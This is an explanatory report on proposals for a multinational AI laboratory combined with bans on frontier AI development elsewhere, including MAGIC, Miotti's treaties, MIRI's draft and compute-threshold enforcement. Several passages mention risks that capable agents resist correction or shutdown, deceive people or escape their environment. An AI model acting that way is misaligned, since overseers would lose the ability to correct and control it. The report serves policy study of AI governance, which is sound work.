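# Multilateral consortia for building safe AI alongside restrictions on national development

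## What is meant by a joint international project to build safe AI?

A joint international project to build safe AI is a laboratory that develops AI and that several governments own and oversee together. Many proposals would only add this publicly run developer to the companies already at work. A smaller number would also have states agree that nobody outside the shared laboratory may develop powerful general AI. The laboratory would build AI that its members intend to be safe and share the benefits among them.

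The *consortium* is the shared laboratory. The *restraint* is the binding ban or cap on developing powerful general AI anywhere else, and *exclusivity* is the rule that only the consortium may exceed the limit. An *inspectorate* checks whether states and companies follow the rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material, but builds no AI.

### The basic terms

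Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the data well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them effectively has the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

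Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why compute is an attractive target for regulators. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and suppliers can refuse to sell them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. Training at the largest scale also takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making chips.

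A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so proposals often use training compute as a stand-in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses "frontier" for training runs larger than any yet carried out, and sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need a little under four months to complete such a run, even running perfectly. Compute thresholds appeal largely because runs of this size are hard to hide.

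A cap on training compute, set in FLOP, allows more capable models over time unless regulators lower it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Cheaper chips account for some of this decline. Better algorithms account for the rest, and they weaken the cap because they achieve the same performance with fewer operations.

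A general AI agent is a system that acts on its own to pursue goals across many kinds of task. Software that predicts how a protein folds is powerful but narrow. A chatbot that explains how to book a trip is general, but a person still does the booking. An agent searches for options, pays for the trip, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that humans do, but authors differ on how capable it must be. Because the term is so contested, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists other people's definitions in a table and doesn't give its own. A treaty that banned "AGI" would first have to settle on a definition, which may be another reason why proposals so often define limits in FLOP instead.

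Researchers who want limits on general agents, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, worry about losing control of what they build. The underlying engineering problem, according to Ho and colleagues, who include Bengio, is that it is hard to build systems that act as intended in novel circumstances, and it may get harder. They add that as systems become more capable, the incentive grows to use them where an accident could do serious damage around the world.

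Agents make this worse because they work through long chains of steps, so they run into situations their makers never tested, and often nobody checks their actions before they take effect. Whatever its goal, an agent will probably do better with more resources and worse if somebody switches it off, so a very capable one might resist correction. Engineers also can't make a general-purpose system safe in the usual way, by listing what it can do and guarding against each item.

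Ho and colleagues point out that experts disagree on whether advanced AI could pose an extinction risk. Their case for international action also rests on more familiar dangers that do not require an AI agent with goals of its own, such as people using AI to design toxic chemicals or write malware.

### Forbidding, inspecting and building

An international body can forbid an activity, inspect for it, or carry it out. The nuclear regime separates prohibition from inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material. Belfield makes the same division for AI, with an "NPT for AI" and an "IAEA for AI" as separate institutions. A third institution, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, would build the AI.

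An "IAEA for AI" normally means an inspectorate, while a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, normally means an organization that builds AI or does research. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a scheme that includes both. Its agency would monitor and verify, and chip imports would be restricted so that only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of compute. Its "CERN for AI" would centralize the training of frontier models in a single facility, which would then share the models under the agency's supervision.

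Neither nickname refers to a prohibition. An inspectorate can only check a limit that states have already agreed on, and a laboratory can open without any limit. People who treat the two labels as rival answers to one question tend to overlook this.

In the most careful classification of the possibilities, Ho and colleagues list eight functions in two groups. Four concern research and its spread: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Ho and colleagues then combine these functions into four model institutions.

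| Model institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research base; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries adopt them, possibly monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology |
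| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire cutting-edge AI and distribute it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together, with compute and model access, for technical safety work | CERN; ITER, the fusion experiment | Access to companies' models; drawing safety staff away from them |

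The consortium most resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative, but only loosely. The Collaborative could buy access from existing companies or pay them to innovate, and its design does not require them to stop development. None of the eight functions is an outright ban on development. The closest are monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, which both presuppose a rule that someone else has made.

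Ho and colleagues speculate that access to the Collaborative's safe technology could reward countries for joining a regime that demands stricter regulation or restricts military AI. However, when they rate whether each function would help manage geopolitical risk, they give a "yes" to monitoring compliance and to controlling inputs, but only a "maybe" to developing frontier AI jointly. These ratings are the judgements of eleven specialists, but they show that someone can take the international problem seriously and still be unsure whether a joint laboratory would help.

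### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

Two publications, a year apart, use CERN as a precedent for different projects. The table cites it for the AI Safety Project, which would not necessarily train frontier models, while the Future of Life Institute's scheme cites it for a single facility that would train all of them. Darryl Wright, in a project for an AI governance course that began in October 2023, had already complained that some proposals were vague and did not make clear whether they were meant to promote safety or capabilities.

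Sastry and colleagues sort versions of a "CERN for AI" by technical objective. The most general version would provide computing power to any large AI research project, just as physicists share an accelerator that none of their universities could afford. The paper also distinguishes three narrower versions: a "CERN for AI Safety", a "CERN for AI for Good" and a "CERN for Frontier AI".

The safety version is a research centre that produces knowledge about how to understand and control AI systems. Gary Marcus backs a centre of this type in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* and says he first called for a CERN for AI in 2017. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has published an essay on whether the CERN model could let countries work on AI's problems in a depoliticised setting.

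Such a centre would depend on the companies it studied for access to their advanced models. Ho and colleagues explain that this access might let its staff copy the weights or work out how to replicate the system, so companies have good business reasons to refuse. Some research avoids this problem, because researchers can design tests of a model's behaviour by sending it queries from outside. Research on a model's internal mechanisms does require the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model.

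A laboratory for public-good applications would apply AI to medicine, clean energy or development, and scientists have their own version of the idea. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*, the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) urged the scientific community to develop an institutional response after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. His concern is who does science and on what terms, which has little to do with restraining anyone's AI development.

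In Brussels, a joint international AI project mostly means a European competitor to the American firms. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* traces that network's call for publicly owned AI infrastructure back to 2018. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Belgian think tank, wants an institute that invents trustworthy AI in Europe. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens's case, which is about technological sovereignty.

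The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a wider partnership of "AI bridge powers", broadly the states with their own AI capacity that rank behind the United States and China. It argues that such a partnership can produce frontier models and that its members' sovereignty depends on doing so. The partnership may well care about safety, but it would add another competitor in frontier AI without asking the others to stop.

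The remaining kind of joint project develops frontier AI on behalf of everybody. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage describes pooling the resources of many countries and companies into a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, to ensure that the technology is secure, safe and in the global interest. Sastry and colleagues' "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models safely and for broadly shared benefit.

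Descriptions of a CERN for AI often conflate a joint project that trains frontier models with one that is the only project allowed to train them. Companies could be persuaded to join a shared project because it has more computers and better people, but making it exclusive requires law. The clearest example of an exclusive project is MAGIC, the multinational AGI consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, which would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI.

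From here on, this report considers the version in which a joint project is the only developer of powerful AI and everyone else is restrained from building it. This version requires far more of its members than a research centre or a European champion would. A country that accepts the restraint gives up the option of building its own powerful AI and has to rely on a body it only partly controls, whereas a country that joins a safety institute can leave and lose very little.

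### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Who | Proposal or statement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ho and colleagues | Four model institutions |
| October 2023 | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | MAGIC |
| October 2023 | Marcus | CERN for AI safety |
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues | Varieties of "CERN for AI" |
| March 2024 | Scientific Advice Mechanism of the European Commission | "CERN for AI in Science" |
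| July 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Monitoring agency and "CERN for AI" |
| July 2024 | Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission | European AI Research Council |
| September 2024 | CFG | European "CERN for AI" |
| February 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen, in Paris | "CERN of AI" |
| July 2025 | Belfield | Four institutions for frontier AI |
| November 2025 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Partnership of "AI bridge powers" |
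| February 2026 | Hoos and Irgens | Pan-European research centre |
| September 2026 | Koukoulopoulos | "CERN for AI-assisted science" |

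## How would a ban on outside development and a single joint laboratory work together?

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the fullest account of how to pair a ban with a joint laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC's member states would outlaw advanced AI development everywhere else. The authors distrust audits of finished models because a system might gain dangerous abilities partway through training, so they want constant oversight during training and a way to abort it. They conclude that this requires a monopoly, with one tightly controlled facility and a moratorium on all other development at the same level.

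The ban is supposed to help the laboratory by removing its competitors. Safer designs may be slower and less capable, so in a race the unsafe ones would win customers. The laboratory, in turn, is supposed to help the ban by giving states a reason to join, since members would share what it produces, and by doing the research that might one day make powerful AI safe to build.

### From national bans to a joint laboratory

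Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, would first each impose a moratorium at home. Those national bans would then be the foundation for a treaty setting up MAGIC, the joint laboratory. The United States and China could champion the project, provided they promised early and credibly that every other country could take part.

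Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a timetable for this sequence. The paper was published just before the UK government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and addressed its recommendations to the governments attending. One major country, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, would issue an order capping training compute. It would then build what Miotti calls a kill switch: a register of large training runs, a small monitoring team, a direct line to the companies and the authority to halt a run or withdraw a model. Officials would hold regular drills, such as arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The same country would draft a treaty for a second summit six months later, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year of the first summit.

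A second summit took place in 2024. According to a brief by ControlAI, the nonprofit Miotti founded, the summit led to a commitment to build national AI safety institutes, but the companies' promises stayed voluntary.

Under this sequence, the first country to act stops its own companies before any other country has agreed to anything, and before the laboratory meant to make up for the loss exists. Miotti proposes putting pressure on states that stay out, through export controls on advanced chips and sanctions if necessary, and giving states that join access to MAGIC's technical expertise. The United States is best placed to apply that pressure because it dominates chip design, but it also has the most to give up because its companies build the most advanced systems.

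### The two thresholds

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest regulating training runs by total compute. A run at or above the Frontier Threshold would come under mandatory national oversight, with closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. A run at or above the higher Horizon Threshold would be illegal by default. They propose setting the Horizon Threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP and give no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

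*Taking control* keeps both tiers, renames them the "danger threshold" and the "moratorium threshold", and makes the lower one much stricter. A company whose model falls between the two would have to convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that the model keeps the risk of human extinction acceptably low. Miotti takes the idea from nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the extra cancer risk a reactor may impose on its neighbours to 0.1% and leaves operators to show that they meet the limit. For AI, the evidence might include a convincing case that the system can't deceive people on its own initiative, or a demonstration that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

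Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe in this sense. If regulators applied the test honestly, nobody would pass it, and the middle band would be closed as firmly as the top one. The lower threshold would then matter more than the higher one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty that *Taking control* cites, sets the lower threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which the outright ban begins.

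The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take if every chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause. Real runs take longer, often two or three times as long.

| Training compute | One chip | 100 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP (draft treaty's danger threshold) | about 12 days | under 3 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (proposed ban) | about 32 years | about 4 months | about 28 hours |
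| 10²⁶ FLOP (Belfield's frontier threshold) | about 3,200 years | about 32 years | about 4 months |

A university group with one good chip could exceed the 10²¹ FLOP limit in a fortnight, so the limit would not apply only to giant data centres.

The ban's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Miotti describes as around the size of ChatGPT, was already below the frontier in October 2023. GPT-4 had been on sale for seven months by then, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, roughly twenty times the limit. Belfield's 10²⁶ is a hundred times the MAGIC figure. Companies rarely publish the training compute of their newest models, but it is hard to see how any frontier model of 2026 could fit under 10²⁴. The cap would forbid developers from training replacements for those models, along with many cheaper models that are not considered frontier.

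Miotti's reasons for setting the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP are loose. One is an old forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's processing power in time for AGI in the 2020s. Another is GPT-4's exam results, including a score at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The paper adds that several AI leaders expected human-level systems within a few years, and that most AI development uses far less than 10²⁴ FLOP anyway. These are reasons for a low cap, but none explains why it should be 10²⁴ rather than 10²³ or 10²⁵. The paper also gets the trade-off backwards at one point, warning that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is too low, when the risk comes from setting it too high.

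Other proposals use a similar threshold but are less restrictive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let developers exceed a compute limit if they accepted audits, and let an international network of safety institutes order a pause when it judged the risk unacceptable. MAGIC would instead prohibit anyone outside the joint laboratory from exceeding the limit.

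### Enforcing the ban through clouds and chips

Hausenloy and colleagues would start with cloud-computing companies, because almost every AI developer works with one. Each member state would order the providers on its territory to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of runs for business reasons. That is a little optimistic, because Google sells cloud computing and also trains its own frontier models in its own data centres. The state would be asking Google to report on itself.

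Member states would also have to verify one another's enforcement. For this, the paper draws on the "IAEA for AI" proposals, under which inspectors might need physical access to data centres. The scheme therefore includes an inspectorate, though the paper discusses it only briefly.

In the longer term, members would control the hardware. In 2023, most buyers could purchase advanced AI chips without anyone recording where the chips went. The paper suggests a directory of chips and export controls on the chips, their designs and the machines that make them. The export controls would keep countries outside the agreement below the limit and punish members that broke it. The paper quotes an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. It predicts that this number will grow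 as chips get cheaper and investment grows.

### Why the limit has to fall

Because better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed cap, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time. The draft treaty provides for this with a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the figures.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *g* each year. To hold ability constant, the cap after *t* years would have to be

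C(t) = 10²⁴ / gᵗ

If *g* were 2, for illustration, the cap would fall to about 1.25 × 10²³ after three years, and a hundred chips could reach it in about two weeks. After ten years it would be close to 10²¹, which one chip could reach in twelve days. As the cap falls, enforcement gradually loses the advantage that enormous runs are hard to hide. The MAGIC paper acknowledges that a compute threshold may become unworkable once advanced models are small and cheap to build.

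The laboratory's research could accidentally speed up AI development elsewhere. One way to make AI safer is to find methods that get the same ability from a smaller opaque model. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if those methods leaked, others could apply them to the largest models available and make those models much more capable. They propose that MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

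Another response is to restrict research as well as training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. Restricting research deals with the cause more directly than an annual meeting in Geneva. It is also far more intrusive, because an algorithm can be an idea in somebody's head, which inspectors cannot count.

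Lowering the cap creates a legal difficulty that the draft treaty doesn't address. Its second article forbids the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the moratorium threshold, and makes no exception for models that were legal when they were trained. A company could train a model at half the limit and, a few years later, be committing an offence merely by keeping it. The treaty also counts 32-bit operations, while developers do most of their training with less precise numbers that are faster to process. Under a literal reading, the cap would miss most of the arithmetic in a modern training run.

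### When the laboratory may go further

MAGIC itself would be restricted in what it could build above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that it start by experimenting with models as capable as the largest of the day, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. Instead of scaling these up, it would look for designs that are easier to interpret and whose abilities have known bounds, and try to produce a provably safe model that matches existing ones. If that worked, MAGIC would slowly move on to more capable models. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

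This rule has no timetable, and the laboratory could stay at the first step indefinitely while the ban continued outside. The proposal seems to allow for that, since it describes MAGIC's job as building AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible, and acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer designs MAGIC is meant to find. But a state deciding whether to join would have to take seriously the possibility that the ban would be permanent and the laboratory would remain a research institute.

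The paper doesn't say what would count as proof, or who would judge it. Miotti's other two texts from that autumn set a weaker standard. In *Taking control*, MAGIC may go ahead once its researchers and world leaders have "compelling affirmative evidence" that they can develop powerful AI safely. Under the draft treaty, an international agency with similar evidence could lift the moratorium threshold altogether. That is a bigger step than letting one laboratory continue, because it would also end the compute ban on everyone else.

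### What stays legal, and what the proposal leaves open

Most AI development would continue outside the joint laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples of narrow systems that the ban would not cover. Safety research could also continue elsewhere, and in one version of the plan MAGIC would act as a "compute bank" whose machines approved researchers could use remotely. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider replacing the single site with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

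The promise to leave narrow AI alone is hard to keep under a limit in FLOP, which measures the size of a training run and not the breadth of the model's abilities. A very large model of protein structures would break the limit just as a chatbot would, unless it were exempted. The more serious problem is with models below the paper's Frontier Threshold. The paper says that these models take supervised actions and are largely controllable, which was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, but a compute limit does not stop a developer from turning a smaller model into an agent that acts without supervision.

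Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws and rules would enforce it. They call MAGIC one possible scenario and one positive vision of the future. The omission is fair for a short paper, but the rest of the proposal depends on what is left out. Each enforcement measure is plausible on its own, but the paper does not explain why the leading countries and companies would accept them.

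### How Miotti's position developed

Between 2023 and 2026 Miotti kept the ban and gradually stopped talking about the laboratory. Two of Miotti's papers from 2023 already differ in how much weight they give the laboratory. The consortium is most powerful in *Taking control*, where it sets the thresholds, certifies national regulators, enforces the cap and is the only body exempt from it. The draft treaty imposes the ban immediately but only commits states to negotiate in good faith about an agency. The agency would primarily enforce the ban, with research on controlling powerful AI as a second task.

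*A Narrow Path* followed in 2024. Its lead author was Miotti, according to *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024), a webinar Q&A about it. The plan has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of national laws and institutions meant to stop anyone developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the controls survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", humanity works out the science needed for transformative AI under human control.

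This plan keeps the joint laboratory, now called GUARD, as one of its Phase 1 institutions. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* interpreted its core idea as a version of the "Intelligence Manhattan Project" with a ban on competitors, which is close to MAGIC. However, the order is now stricter. Robert Whitfield, chair of the One World Trust's trustees and a speaker at the webinar, said that work on Phase 1 could start early but that development towards AGI had to be paused first.

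The plan also relies less on compute alone. Phase 0 would still license models above a certain size, but it would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to escape the environment they run in. Some readers thought the rule against AI improving AI was too broad. The authors replied that it covered only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimization rather than write by hand. One reader answered that this describes nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. The reader was right, which shows how hard it is to write a ban that covers dangerous systems without covering others.

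ControlAI has also promoted a much milder step. In its brief, it asks governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators with authority over models above certain compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence.

By late 2025 the public argument was about prohibition. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, points to the ozone hole as a threat the world ended by acting together quickly. The earlier MAGIC paper used the same example to emphasize that, under the Montreal Protocol, industry moved from ozone-destroying chemicals to a safer substitute. MAGIC was meant to supply the equivalent substitute for AI.

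*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) proposes a ban but does not mention a joint laboratory. It begins with Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and argues that the American government's response, voluntary reviews and export controls, falls far short. It calls for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work for an international agreement. Members would monitor the chip supply chain, which depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and NVIDIA in the United States, and would use satellite images to find large data centres. They could answer violations with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti warns that the resources needed to build superintelligence might shrink so far within a few years that monitoring becomes impossible,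 and so treats the falling-cap problem as a reason to act soon.

The essay doesn't reject a laboratory, and may omit one only because it is a short article for a general audience. But it also says that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people. Anyone with that view has less reason to include a shared laboratory in the opening offer.

The scope of the ban has changed too. In 2023 Miotti wanted to outlaw training at the level of ChatGPT, whereas a ban on superintelligence, read literally, would not cover today's models. But regulators can't tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate proposal for such a ban, solves this with a legal presumption that any unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. A rule like that brings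 back the compute threshold, and most of the argument is again about where to set it.

In September 2026, Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" before banning superintelligent AI (2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had already proposed bills for a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to support Alex Sobel's UK bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

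## Does a ban need a joint laboratory, or is inspection enough?

States can outlaw a technology without building it together. The countries that banned biological weapons in the 1970s did not set up a shared germ-weapons laboratory to make up for the loss, and Miotti's latest proposal for a ban on superintelligence doesn't mention a laboratory either. Anyone who wants one has to show that it does something for the ban that inspectors and export controls can't. The argument has four premises:

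- States give up development more readily if they keep a share in its results.
- A ban with no way forward loses support over time.
- Companies in a competitive market will not build safer designs.
- A single site is easier to watch than many.

### A share in the results

A rough calculation shows where a share would help. Suppose that living under the ban is worth *S* to a state, and that its share in the laboratory's products is worth *B*. If the state breaks the agreement and races ahead, it has a probability *p* of gaining a decisive lead before the others can respond. That lead would be worth *G*, and the state expects losses of *L* from retaliation or an AI disaster. It keeps the agreement as long as

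S + B > pG − L

The laboratory raises *B*. Inspection lowers *p*, because early warning gives the others time to respond. Sanctions and fear of the technology both raise *L*. A government convinced that the race could kill everyone would stay in the agreement even with *B* at zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, relies on this fear, arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt.

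Inspectors can report an illegal training run but can't stop it, so with inspection alone a state might comply at first and defect later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two powers that can either join an agreement, which preserves the balance between them, or race, which risks a catastrophe for both. If the leading powers thought a later defection plausible, an agreement that relied only on verification would become unstable.

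A joint laboratory would only partly fix that. If a decisive lead means military dominance, *G* is enormous, and a share in new medicines will not outweigh it. The share would also appeal least to the United States and China, the states whose restraint matters most, because they would be giving up their own AI industries for part-ownership of one laboratory.

States probably need some incentive to join a ban, but it can be simpler than a share in a joint laboratory. Members of the NPT keep access to civilian nuclear technology without owning part of a nuclear weapons project. The MIRI draft similarly lets members own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while chip exports to non-members face a presumption of denial.

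### A way out of the ban

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties end. None of them sets out conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and can lapse. Their terms for ending mostly cover members who want to leave early.

Some open-ended bans have lasted anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and no end date. No country has withdrawn, although Boris Yeltsin admitted Russia had violated it. But few governments thought they were giving up much when they signed. Finke assumes that the signatories of an AI limit would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial, sustained rise in economic growth. The pressure to end that limit would be much stronger, so the premise is more convincing for AI than for biological weapons.

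States would then need a test for when to raise the limit. Finke rates several tests on how well each would track the real danger, how easily states could verify the result, how much sovereignty they would keep, and how well earlier treaties support the idea.

| Test for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
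| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the test later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A global project gets its only high rating because everyone can see whether it exists. Its existence would not show that anybody can build powerful AI safely, and its staff would still have to work out when to proceed. If the test for ending the ban required a particular state to take part, that state could prolong the ban by not joining.

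Finke recommends a simpler arrangement, in which the limit would last five years while a new organization drafted conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on the draft, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state that wanted the limit gone could apparently end it by rejecting both the draft and an extension, which is a serious flaw. Still, the plan offers a way forward without the new organization training any models.

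### Safe designs and the market

Finke describes the leading developers as rivals who say they would like to slow down and spend more on safety, but can't because the others would overtake them. A single project would escape that pressure. An enforced ban would remove it too, since no company could get ahead by building what the ban forbids. The remaining problem is who would pay for research into safer designs when companies can't sell anything bigger.

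Companies might pay for some of the research, since proof of safety could reopen the market. Finke expects them to work hard to pass whatever test the treaty sets, whether or not they care about its purpose, which is a good reason to fund researchers publicly as well. MIRI's earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, provides for voluntary contributions to research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and interpretability (understanding how the systems work inside). Voluntary contributions are weak support for the research needed to end the ban.

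This is a decent case for a well-funded public research institute. It doesn't support exempting a laboratory from the limit unless the research needs models larger than the limit allows.

### One site or many

Partners in a joint project have to tell one another when a large training run will start, how long it will last, and what compute and data it will use. Belfield points out that a national project could hide these details more easily. The partners could pass a redacted version to rival powers, and the project could eventually become the main site for monitoring like that used in arms control.

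One laboratory is easier to monitor than twenty, but a complete ban is easier to monitor than either, because any large training run that inspectors find is a violation. Exempting a single site also doesn't reduce the work of searching everywhere else, which is most of what inspectors have to do.

A joint laboratory would not make undeclared computing clusters easier to find. The MIRI draft would give members 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

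### The case for inspection first

Some people who want limits on AI regard the joint laboratory as a distraction. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research will supply neither. Without a pause, a new public laboratory would start well behind the companies and become another competitor.

Under some proposals, governments would first agree on red lines, which are things no developer may build or no AI system may do, and then set up an inspectorate to check compliance. They could work out the technical details later. States took a similar approach to protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research without requiring cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added the cuts later.

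The nuclear precedent fits the sequence less well, because states created the inspectorate before the prohibition it now helps to police. Belfield notes that the IAEA opened in 1957, about a decade before the NPT, and needed thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. But states created both without a shared bomb laboratory, which matters more for this argument.

Red lines also require less of governments. A state can back a limit without helping pay for an enormous data centre in another country, and setting up an agency is easier than merging companies whose leaders are rivals. The inspection-first side concedes that a real pause combined with a merger of the leading companies' laboratories would be worth backing, but argues that this won't happen.

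Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is more hopeful, tentatively calling an international AGI project feasible and desirable. It argues more confidently that somebody should work out the best versions in detail now, in case an event suddenly changes the political mood. A government could follow both pieces of advice by pressing for red lines while keeping a plan for a joint laboratory ready.

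Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues that an inspectorate for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. Iran had IAEA inspectors for decades, but Israel and then the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors can establish some of what a country is doing, but other governments still have to decide how to respond. A joint laboratory would at least give those governments something to offer besides threats, though it would be less useful with a country that wanted its own programme because it didn't trust them.

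### Halting without building

The MIRI draft, from November 2025, shows what a halt without a joint developer would look like. The United States and China would lead it, and the main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code and data; written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only |
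| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without a special exemption |
| Further training of an existing model | Illegal above 10²³ FLOP |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban on new training starts at the same level as MAGIC's but defines more carefully what stays legal. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep their chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would continue, and some large training runs could be exempted, for example to develop self-driving cars. The ban improves on Miotti's draft treaty in how it treats existing models and counts low-precision arithmetic.

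The drafters would restrict research too, although they say they are not excited about it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs, because 3⁴·² is about 100. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the drafters think states could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

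A joint laboratory would fit awkwardly into this scheme because its staff might be doing the research that everyone else had to stop, and anyone planning to cheat would badly want their results.

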